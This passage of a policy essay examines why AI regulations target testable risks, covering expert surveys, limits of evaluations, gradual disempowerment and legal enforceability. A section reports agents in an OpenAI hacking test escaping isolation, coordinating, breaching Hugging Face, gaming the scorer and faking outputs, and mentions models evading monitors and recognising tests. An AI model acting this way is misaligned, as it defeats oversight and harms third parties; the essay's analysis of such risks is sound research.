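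Maynard says that Fable 5, an Anthropic model, wrote an earlier version of the paper during two days of detailed exchanges with him and contributed some ideas he might not have had himself. He then spent three days rewriting it alone. Anthropic is one of the four companies he compares, so readers have a particular reason to check what he says about it against the documents, which are public.

### Are the chosen risks the most severe?

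A regulator who chose risks by severity alone might pick weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period from 2025 to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

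They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and then assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for five of the risks.

| Risk | Without new safeguards | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
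| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 16.6% | 7% |

Severity is a reasonable explanation for the duties on weapons and cyberattacks, but it does not explain why there are so few on the centralisation of power. The experts gave the two risks average severity scores of 3.49 and 3.47 out of 5, and the margins of error around the risks' probabilities of catastrophe overlap widely. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent and the centralisation of power second with 23.5 per cent.

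False or misleading information fits this explanation just as poorly. Experts ranked it fifth of the 24 risks for average severity, and benchmarks test heavily for hallucinations, which are one form of it, but few strict duties cover it. One likely reason is that millions of small errors may do great damage without causing any single large incident. OpenAI looks for harm that people would feel at once or could not reverse, and California's law counts the damage from a single incident.

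These ratings are opinions, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, so some risks had as few as 34 raters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also acknowledges that the experts may have found it easier to picture a security disaster than a gradual social change, which could have raised the scores for weapons. The survey took place between September and November 2025, after the EU had published its code, so it can't show what the code's drafters believed when they chose their four risks.

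Other critics think severity has had too much influence. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, complains that politicians and technology entrepreneurs increasingly treat AI safety as a matter of human extinction, and so neglect risks "we can already measure and reduce". She and a colleague reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found that very few dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. If she is right about the public debate, politicians have been neglecting measurable risks, which is the opposite of the streetlight effect. This would help to explain why loss of control appears in European and Californian law even though the tests for it are weak.

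### Can developers control them?

A rule for AI developers might reasonably concentrate on what developers can change. They can train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, filter its answers and protect its files from theft. They can do much less about how an economy divides the gains from AI. OpenAI gave a similar reason for removing persuasion, saying that many of the risks required solutions from society as a whole.

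The experts in the Delphi study distinguished less clearly between the risks. For nearly all of the 24 risks, their median rating was that developers of general-purpose AI were "highly" or "primarily" responsible. But Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of what an actor is able to do, what it ought to do and how far it causes the harm, so a developer could be rated highly responsible for a problem that it causes but cannot solve. Saeri and colleagues think that safeguards on models cannot resolve the causes of concentrated power, and they assign those causes to competition policy, labour protections and other forms of governance.

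The estimates in the table above roughly indicate which risks the experts thought could be reduced. They expected practical efforts by companies and governments to cut the probability of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by about 43 per cent, and from the centralisation of power by about 39 per cent. They expected a larger proportional cut, about 58 per cent, for competitive dynamics, although no developer can test a model for a race between companies. The experts therefore seem to think that risks without model tests can be reduced too. But the risks with model tests may be the ones that a developer can reduce without help from governments or rivals.

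Developers' limited control over concentrated power is a good explanation for why company policies leave it out, but it doesn't account well for their light treatment of hallucination and bias, which arise inside the model and which developers can readily work on.

### Do they belong to national security?

Governments employed experts on weapons and cyberattacks long before language models became a concern, and those experts had budgets, access to secrets and laws to enforce. A new AI rule can draw on all of this. In the Delphi study, experts agreed that the national security sector was highly or extremely vulnerable to dangerous AI capabilities and to AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks.

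Different groups test different risks, which fits this explanation. Reuel and colleagues looked at reports by the UK government's AI Security Institute and two private evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, but excluded them because they covered subjects such as biosecurity. Independent researchers did most of the rigorous work on bias and unequal performance. A risk that interests a security agency may therefore get good tests and strict duties for the same reason, without one causing the other.

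Security agencies' interest doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear risks, which belong to national security as clearly as any AI risk does. Secrecy can put a government in sole charge of a danger while making it harder for a company to test. The agencies' interest also doesn't explain OpenAI's strict duties on AI self-improvement.

### Do they suit the companies?

Some critics argue that AI companies have directed regulators towards risks that make their products look powerful. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the industry "has been permitted to set the terms of debate" and that journalists accept its warnings of extinction too readily. Testability is a poor explanation for the attention to loss of control. A better one could be that companies benefit from talk of immensely capable machines, but people who sincerely thought loss of control was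 the gravest risk would give it the same attention.

The range of risks that rules cover is consistent with company influence but doesn't prove it. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 laws, policies and other instruments on how well they addressed 29 kinds of risk. A score of 0 meant the instrument ignored the risk, and a 3 meant it included provisions and a way to enforce them. The average was 0.64, and economic and societal risks received almost no coverage. Franklin argues that the better-covered risks overlap with the companies' commercial interests. This makes some sense, since a company that protects its model from thieves is also protecting its most valuable property. But one person assigned the scores, and an overlap of interests doesn't show that companies chose the risks.

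The newsletter AI Central argues that the safety rules under discussion in September 2026 would favour the largest companies, because only they could easily afford the audits and legal staff. It also argues that companies that release their models for anyone to download could not meet some of the requirements. This may be a fair objection to the form of the rules, but it doesn't explain why they cover some risks and not others, since an audit for manipulation would burden a small company just as much as an audit for cyberattacks.

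The duties also burden the large companies. OpenAI had to suspend a significant amount of research when it tightened security for its most capable cyber model, and it had opposed four Californian AI bills before reversing its position that September. Better evidence of self-interest is that companies have figures for their energy use and moderation workforces but tend to publish them only when customers or regulators give them a reason to.

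### Where the explanations disagree

No single explanation accounts for every case. The table below compares five groups of risks. The entries in the first three columns are judgements, and some are open to dispute.

| Risk | Can a developer test for it? | Would the harm be sudden and countable in deaths or dollars? | Can a developer reduce it alone? | OpenAI's strictest duties | Tests required by the EU code |
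|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Largely | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Poorly | Yes | Largely | Only for self-improvement | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes | Seldom | Partly | No | Yes |
| Hallucination and bias | Yes | Seldom | Largely | No | Not as separate risks |
| Concentration of power | No | Seldom | Hardly | No | No |

Being testable is not enough for a risk to be chosen. Hallucination and bias have more public test questions than any other risk in the EU's scheme, but neither has a threshold in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI also dropped persuasion, even though it had scores and a threshold.

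Legislators don't treat good tests as necessary for including a risk, either. The EU code requires companies to assess loss of control even though Prandi and colleagues found no questions on evading oversight or self-replication in the benchmarks they studied. California's law also names loss of control. The EU requires measurable tiers only once a risk is on the list.

OpenAI's own framework comes closer to requiring that a risk be testable. Long-range autonomy and self-replication could lead to sudden, countable harm, and a developer can do a lot about them, but OpenAI demoted them because it did not understand them well enough to track them. This is the clearest case of a developer dropping strict duties for a risk because it was hard to measure, not because the danger was judged to be small.

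Across the table, whether a risk involves sudden and countable harm predicts strict duties better than whether a test for it exists. This explains the strict duties on weapons and cyberattacks, the legal attention to loss of control, and OpenAI's neglect of hallucination, bias and persuasion. It does not explain the inclusion of manipulation in the EU code and Google DeepMind's policy, which evidently rest on a broader idea of harm. Testability was therefore one influence among several, stronger in company policies than in laws, and how rule-makers define severe harm seems to have mattered at least as much.

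Concentration of power, which critics often cite, cannot show whether these risks were chosen for their testability, because it fails all three tests in the table. Even if there were a reliable way to measure it, it would probably still fall outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

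## What do model tests leave out, and can it be shown to matter more?

Even if testability was only one reason for choosing the risks that get strict duties, the choice would still be bad if some risks without model-level tests were at least as serious as those with them. The third premise of the charge is that such risks exist. Critics have trouble supporting it because the usual way to compare two dangers is to measure both. They can at least explain why tests miss a given harm, which helps separate harms that a longer or better test would catch from those that no test of a model could show.

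### Harms that depend on the setting

The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where people will use it. They give the example of a phishing email, which warns of a deadline and asks the reader to click on a link, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They make the same argument about disinformation, citing research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had fifty times the effect of false ones, so even a model that wrote only true statements could supply a propaganda campaign.

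One exception is sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their argument mainly to misuse, and think it applies less strongly to failures such as bias and accidents. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, objects to any blanket rule about where safeguards belong, since some work best in the model and others in the product or the place of use. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also see a use for model tests. They want testers to warn early of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can strengthen defences such as email scanners.

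Part of their essay is now out of date. In early 2024, they could argue that information about pathogens was already on the internet and that a would-be bioterrorist would struggle with the other steps, such as getting materials and growing cells. OpenAI has since rated its GPT-6.2 models High in biology, which it defines as being able to give a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon. If that rating is right, the tested risk is more serious than it looked when critics began to complain about model tests, and an untested risk now has to be worse to match it.

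Engineers in older fields routinely consider where a system will be used when they assess its safety. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that safety assessments of self-driving cars consider the road layout, speed limits and weather, whereas work on frontier models typically examines hazards apart from any particular use. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that making one part safer may not reduce the harm much. The United States built a $14.5 billion flood-control system in response to a levee failure during Hurricane Katrina, but other crumbling infrastructure and weakened public services had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay argues that chatbot developers make a similar mistake. They block answers with forbidden content, but some users talk to a chatbot for so long that its safety training stops working.

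In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) separates "model risks", such as help with biological weapons, from "deployment risks", which arise between a system, the institution that uses it and the people it affects. Her examples include credit scoring that excludes informal workers, automated welfare decisions with no means of appeal, and medical translation that fails in untested languages. She cites a UN scientific panel's finding that machine translation had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. Orembo also thinks that safety rules written in rich countries assume working courts, data protection authorities and a strong press. Without these, a company can publish a risk report and no one will act on it.

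A model-level test could catch the translation failure if someone wrote it in the right language, but it could not show that a welfare office has no appeals procedure, because that fault is in the office. Some of the systems Orembo describes may not contain a frontier model at all, in which case placing more duties on frontier developers would not help the people those systems harm.

Unlike most of the harms on OpenAI's list, these have at least happened. Whether they are as grave depends on numbers that Orembo does not give. A danger with a 1 per cent chance each year of killing 100,000 people causes an average of 1,000 deaths a year. Wrong medical translations might kill more people than that or far fewer, and somebody would have to count the deaths to find out.

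### Harms that build up across many systems

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies even if every model passes its tests and does exactly what its user asks. They start by observing that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Governments need people as taxpayers and officials, and firms need them as workers and customers. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for over a century.

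If AI can do work better and at less cost, a firm that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that does not. People then earn a smaller share of income and have less influence over what firms produce. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters, and it can use AI to predict and suppress protest. Attempts to fix this may only move the problem. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and could leave people unable to feed themselves.

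No single model would be at fault in this account, so testing each one would not reveal the problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise describes gradual loss of control as a danger with no single agent or defining event, which people would have to manage mostly through how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the economy could keep growing while people lost their influence over it. Governments would then take false comfort from growth figures, as BP did from injury rates. Kulveit and colleagues admit that there is no outside reference point for judging how well many of these institutions serve people.

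Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out how people respond. The scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, and they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In the past, he argues, people have interpreted new technologies, organised for and against them, and changed their course, so he thinks a smooth decline is unlikely. But he also expects that fear of very advanced AI could itself set off major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

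Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated the question of why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it. They answered that firms made rich by AI would use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and that AI would weaken strikes and protests, which people have used to resist in the past. The disagreement is therefore about timing. Jedlička is probably right if people resist while employers and governments still need them. But history is a poor guide to what happens if they wait until most jobs have gone, because no past government could do without its people.

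Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, goes further than either, claiming that no refinement of risk assessment can work for harms that emerge from interactions among firms, users and regulators. His white paper presents no data, and the case for gradual disempowerment doesn't require so strong a claim. Kulveit and colleagues, who worry about much the same interactions, want better indicators of them. All three works describe how a harm could come about. A persuasive mechanism is a reason to look for a danger, but it isn't enough to estimate a probability that could be compared with the risk of a biological attack.

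### What a test of behaviour cannot establish

Tests can also miss part of a risk that developers do test for. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a capability evaluation can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have an ability that the testers did not draw out.

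The uncertainty in model tests comes mainly from the test conditions, not from the number of attempts. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task under the same conditions, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate under those conditions is below about 3 per cent. But that limit may not hold under other conditions. In a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 5 per cent of one type of task. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it succeeded on 71 per cent when allowed one attempt at each task and on all of them when allowed several. Repeating the original test would have made the 5 per cent figure more precise without showing that better software could raise it.

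When tests miss an ability, how much that matters depends on who might use it. For misuse, testers only need to be better than criminals at drawing out a model's abilities, which may be possible if they have access that criminals lack. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers achieve this in practice, and testers would lose their advantage if the model were stolen. A model acting against its developer's wishes, however, might use abilities that no person had managed to draw out.

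Tests also struggle to establish a model's propensities. Testers can put a model in a situation where it seems able to do harm unnoticed and see whether it does. Misbehaviour is informative, but a model that behaves well may be safe or may have recognised the test. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that tests can forecast what the next model will do. Companies look for an early, milder form of a dangerous ability and count on having time to prepare before the full ability appears, but nothing guarantees that the milder form will come first. Barnett and Thiergart think these limits cannot be overcome as long as evaluation relies on observed behaviour.

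### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, the agents being tested broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, based on six days at OpenAI's premises.

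The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. The agents were supposed to work alone on isolated computers, but they found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. Those 198 tasks, 22 per cent of the total, made up 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the Redwood investigator's own summary, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat. According to their written reasoning, they most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that their cheating would pass. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

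OpenAI could have taken a high score on an earlier hacking test as a warning. If a model can break into well-protected systems, its developer should expect that it can also break out of a test, and should design and monitor the test accordingly. But OpenAI ran its hacking tests partly to learn which safeguards a model would need on release, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Even a High rating would not have helped, because it requires safeguards only for release. The score from the new test would also have come too late, because the agents did the damage during the test.

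The test rated each agent separately, so its scores could not have shown OpenAI that agents would pool their work. They also could not have shown how readily agents would abandon the assigned task to attack another company. The test might not even have measured hacking skill properly, because the scorer could count a cheat as a success. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained false outputs that agents had produced on purpose, although the ones Greenblatt saw were easily noticed trials. This is a case of Goodhart's law in which the model, rather than its developer, corrupts the measure.

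A test score also doesn't measure how a company handles bad news. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed. Staff accidentally erased it while rebuilding the affected system, then resumed testing. By 8 July, the agents had set up another board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

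Critics can fairly cite this as a case in which a company measured an ability and was hurt by something it had not measured. It is weaker support for the claim that untested risks are more serious, because the danger was a cyberattack, one of the risks OpenAI tracks most closely, and the damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data and credentials from Hugging Face, but none of OpenAI's customer data. Another kind of measurement might also have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors but had not turned them on for these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

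That last claim needs an independent check. OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so their success on the same incident is less impressive. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the unauthorised messages had begun in May and agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators did not assess the safeguards or the planned remedies, or confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

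### What has changed since 2024

The incident led OpenAI to measure the kind of propensity that Barnett and Thiergart thought testers had no way to establish. Its evaluation measured how often a model tries to compromise the computer systems around it while working on hacking tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions of ordinary ChatGPT. A developer can therefore measure how often a model misbehaves in one setting, but may be badly wrong to assume the same rate in another. The result also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safety depends on the setting, in a case that doesn't involve misuse.

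Other developments have made their warning more urgent. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for a large review by independent experts, warns that models can change their behaviour to suit the context, which makes testing harder. Chain-of-thought monitors give testers evidence beyond outward behaviour, but GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest that newer models may be better both at evading these monitors and at recognising tests.

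Nobody has found a way to set a firm upper bound on a model's abilities. Companies have begun to act without one, as OpenAI did when it tightened security around Astra before confirming that the model had reached the Critical threshold. This works for hacking because OpenAI's framework already has a threshold and precautions for it. The framework specifies no precautions for a case where OpenAI can't rule out that its models are slowly weakening democracy.

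### How can an unmeasured risk be graver?

Defenders of model tests can answer the third premise by saying that nobody can know that an unmeasured risk is as large as a measured one. Critics might reply that ignorance is itself a reason for concern, and simple arithmetic seems to support them.

Suppose two risks would do equal harm. Risk A has a known probability of 1 per cent. Nobody knows the probability of risk B, but it is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent. Its average is

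(0.1 + 1 + 10)/3 = 3.7 per cent

so B has 3.7 times the expected loss of A. The high possibility adds far more to the average than the low one takes away. In two of the three cases, however, B is no more likely than A, so the critic could not claim that B is probably graver, only that it is graver on average.

The average depends almost entirely on how wide a range the critic assumes. In the table, the middle value stays at 1 per cent and only the other two change.

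| Equally likely probabilities of B | Average | Expected loss compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, 1% and 2% | 1.2% | 1.2 times |
| 0.1%, 1% and 10% | 3.7% | 3.7 times |
| 0.01%, 1% and 100% | 33.7% | 34 times |

A critic who knew nothing about B could justify the last row as easily as the first, and the less anyone knew about a danger, the more alarming it would seem. The weight given to each estimate matters just as much. If the probability of B is either 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, B is worse than A on average only when the 10 per cent figure has more than about a 9 per cent chance of being right. Whether it does is an empirical question that can't be settled by arithmetic.

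Defenders should be equally careful about A, because no model test produces a probability of catastrophe. A biology test may measure how much a model can help someone make a weapon, but it can't measure how many people will try, or how many of them will get the materials and succeed. If those quantities are as uncertain as everything about B, then the range of estimates for A is just as wide, and the apparent contrast between a known risk and an unknown one mostly disappears.

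Uncertainty can justify research even when it doesn't settle which risk is graver. Suppose a safeguard would remove B completely and would cost 2 per cent of the harm B could do. If B's probability is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent, the average is 3.7 per cent, so the safeguard is worth buying. But if researchers first found out the true probability, a government would buy the safeguard only if that was 10 per cent. The average cost, including the expected harm when the government didn't buy it, would fall from 2 per cent of the harm to (0.1 + 1 + 2)/3, or about 1.03 per cent, so the research would be worth up to 0.97 per cent. Research on A would be worth nothing because its probability is already known. This argument also depends on the range, since in the first row of the table no finding would make the safeguard worth more than it cost. Still, its conclusion is more modest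 than the critic's original one, since it is only that a government should find out about B before deciding how strictly to regulate it.

### What can take the place of a measurement?

To avoid guessing at a range, critics usually rely on expert opinion, history or early incidents. Expert opinion is their best support so far. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts thought a catastrophe from the centralisation of power almost as likely as one from weapons and cyberattacks. That fits the third premise, but the experts had never seen either catastrophe, so nobody could check how accurate their past forecasts of such events were. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this lack of past data that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful (*AI Snake Oil*, quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). The objection also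 applies to estimates for weapons. Agreement among experts doesn't remove it, because people who read the same papers may all make the same mistake.

Historical comparisons can show that a mechanism is real. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that these successes made it easier to neglect safety warnings. Nine safe flights were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe, just as a decade without an explosion is weak evidence that a refinery is. But whoever makes the argument chooses the analogies. Casper and colleagues also cite tobacco and climate change, where the warnings proved right and industry used doubt to delay action. An opponent could list technologies that people feared for no good reason. History helps least with gradual disempowerment, because earlier machines replaced people at some tasks and left them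 needed for others, and the scenario begins when AI stops following that pattern.

Incidents are better evidence because something has happened. The Hugging Face attack proved that agents could cooperate across separate tests in ways that nobody had directed. Until then, a sceptic could have dismissed this as speculation. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last. But one incident can't show how often such incidents happen, and what others can learn from it depends on what the company discloses. Casper and colleagues note that after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active,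 whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

Incident reports are also biased toward sudden, visible harms. A break-in leaves records and a victim who complains, while a slow loss of influence produces no single event to report. Orembo expects civil society groups to encounter the harms she describes long before these appear in formal reporting systems. If regulators updated their lists of risks only after incidents, they would learn most about the kinds of harm that already carry the strictest duties.

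Taken together, this evidence makes it reasonable to believe that some untested risks are as grave as the tested ones, but it is too weak to rank the risks. A critic who says that a particular untested risk deserves stricter duties than biological weapons relies on an assumed range that a reasonable opponent could reject.

### How much evidence should a rule need?

Casper and colleagues argue that if legislators insist on a high standard of evidence before they act, they will systematically neglect certain risks, because the evidence is not a representative sample of the dangers. Companies disclose selectively and pay for much of the research, and laboratory studies are poor at predicting effects on society. Researchers' priorities also affect what gets studied. A study of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found that the values they expressed were overwhelmingly about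 system performance, with few about users' rights or ethics.

However, demands for evidence have also been used to oppose rules on risks that can be tested. In 2024, members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill, saying there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties or help to create harmful weapons. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that rules must rest on empirical evidence. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but someone who insists on evidence of actual harm can dismiss that result too. A very high standard of evidence would therefore not have favoured the tested risks, because it would have left California without duties on weapons or any other harm that had not yet happened.

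A low standard has the opposite fault of admitting any fear backed by a plausible story, and the guess with the widest range produces the largest expected loss. Regulators would have no way to choose among hundreds of stories, and companies would spread their safety staff across all of them. In their book, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose the precautionary principle partly for this reason, and think governments should not act on speculative estimates of future AI risk.

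Casper and colleagues try to resolve the dilemma by applying different standards of evidence to different kinds of rules. They distinguish substantive regulation, such as banning a food ingredient, from process regulation, such as requiring nutrition labels. Limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labelling costs less and produces some of the missing knowledge. Regulators who wait for evidence before requiring companies to disclose anything may never get that evidence.

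Casper and colleagues are closer to the researchers they criticise than their argument suggests. Those researchers, who called for evidence-based policy, asked for a high standard of evidence only when a policy is "highly committal". Both groups could accept that a ban needs more evidence than a reporting duty and still disagree about how much a particular rule needs. A duty to study a risk is less burdensome than a ban, but it still takes staff from other work.

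Casper and colleagues make a convincing case for process rules that require companies to investigate untested risks, and it is consistent with the calculation for research on risk B. But the criticism of AI regulation concerns the strictest duties, such as withholding a model until its safeguards are good enough. Casper and colleagues do not show that an untested risk should stop a release while the evidence for it is still poor.

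Governments asked for a scientific assessment of these questions after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley in Britain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the second edition, with contributions from more than 100 experts and advisers nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. It covers effects on the labour market and wider society as well as misuse and malfunctions. It describes an "evidence dilemma", which the law firm Wiggin summarises as a choice between acting quickly on limited evidence, which would hinder innovation somewhat, and waiting until it may be too late. An early rule may also entrench a measure that does not work. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

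Waiting for evidence is more dangerous with some risks than with others. OpenAI survived the Hugging Face attack and could learn from it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would get good evidence of gradual disempowerment only as they were losing the means to act on it. That is a reason to accept weaker evidence when nobody could reverse the harm, but it applies equally to an engineered pandemic, for which developers already have tests.

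## Why might only measurable duties be enforceable?

Even if critics showed that an untested risk was as grave as a biological attack, a legislature would still have to turn that finding into a duty that a regulator could enforce. Defenders of the present rules doubt that anyone can do this without a measurement. They argue that a company must be able to find out in advance what the law requires, a regulator must be able to prove that the company fell short, and a court must be able to check that the regulator decided fairly. Rivals and foreign governments, which may hold back only if others do, must also be able to see that the company complies. A score or a count seems to meet these four needs, and an instruction to be careful doesn't seem to meet any of them.

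### Rules, standards and what they cost

Lawyers distinguish a rule, which defines what is allowed before anyone acts, from a standard, which leaves a judge or official to decide afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard professor of law and economics, compared their costs in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule costs more to write, because somebody must first study the conduct and decide where to draw the line, but a standard costs more to apply, because drivers must guess what a judge will think excessive and the judge must then decide each case. Rules are therefore cheaper when the same situation recurs often, since the cost of one study is spread over thousands of decisions. Standards are cheaper when situations are rare or vary widely, because the legislature does not spend money answering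 questions that never come up.

Suppose a detailed AI safety rule costs $10 million to write and a standard costs $1 million. Deciding whether a model complies costs $50,000 under the rule and $500,000 under the standard. The rule saves $450,000 per decision, so it recovers its extra $9 million after 20 decisions. Police can apply a speed limit 20 times in an afternoon, but six AI developers that each release three major models a year would take a little over a year to reach 20 decisions. If the rule stays useful for five years, it is much cheaper than the standard, but if a new training method makes it obsolete within a year, it never recovers its extra cost.

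By Kaplow's reasoning, the small number of developers and the fast pace of change favour standards, at least for deciding which safeguards are good enough. But he also counts the costs to companies, and a developer that could lose a product worth billions by misjudging what a standard requires will spend heavily to get it right. Because there are few developers, a regulator can reduce this cost by telling each one beforehand whether its plan is acceptable, as tax authorities do for unusual transactions.

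Kaplow's distinction also differs from the one between measurable and unmeasurable duties. A law that bars companies from releasing a frontier model until an outside auditor has examined it is a rule, because everyone knows in advance what it requires, but it contains no score. A company could obey this rule without making anyone safer if the auditor does a poor job. The need for advance notice therefore supports specific duties, of which measurable duties are only one kind.

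### When is a law too vague?

Montana once tried the standard in Kaplow's driving example. From late 1995, the state had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars, only a duty to drive in a "reasonable and prudent" manner. A patrolman ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving 85 miles an hour. In *State v. Stanko* (1998), Montana's supreme court overturned his conviction because ordinary drivers could not tell from the law which speeds were illegal, and the answer depended on the officer. The legislature then set a limit of 75.

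The court was applying an American constitutional doctrine under which a law can be void for vagueness. The doctrine's two purposes are to give people fair warning and to stop officials from enforcing a law as they please. Arbitrary enforcement is a serious worry when a government has power over a handful of very valuable companies. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the US government be able to block dangerous models. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), he wanted to limit this power strictly to four risks and add safeguards against political favouritism.

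A law can satisfy the vagueness doctrine without setting numerical limits. Courts apply the doctrine most strictly to criminal laws and laws that restrict speech, and more leniently to economic regulation, partly because a business can consult lawyers or ask the regulator what a law means. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to criminal penalties under an antitrust law that it read as banning only unreasonable restraints of trade.

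*Johnson v. United States* (2015) suggests what kind of AI law courts might reject. The Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened the sentences of people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply it, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The Court did not doubt laws that apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did. A duty to take reasonable care during training concerns actual conduct, which a company's records can show. A ban on models that might eventually weaken democracy would require a judge to imagine a future society and estimate the danger, which is closer to the clause in *Johnson*. A company could also argue that a duty on manipulation restricts speech.

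European Union law has a comparable principle, legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear enough for people to foresee how they apply. The EU still writes broad duties. For example, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, without giving a figure for what counts as adequate.

### Proving a breach

Defenders have a stronger argument about proof than about notice. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework. If the framework promises four weeks of outside testing, the attorney general can use the testing dates to prove that the company broke its promise. If it promises safeguards that sufficiently reduce a risk, the attorney general has to prove that they didn't reduce it enough, while the company knows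 far more about its model than the attorney general does.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a law requiring risk assessments, testing, external evaluators inside the companies and limits on the pace of development. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports but does not see how to specify one that would be hard to game. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for SB 53 and a separate policy of its own. He thinks outsiders can do no more than notice if a company ignores the spirit of the exercise.

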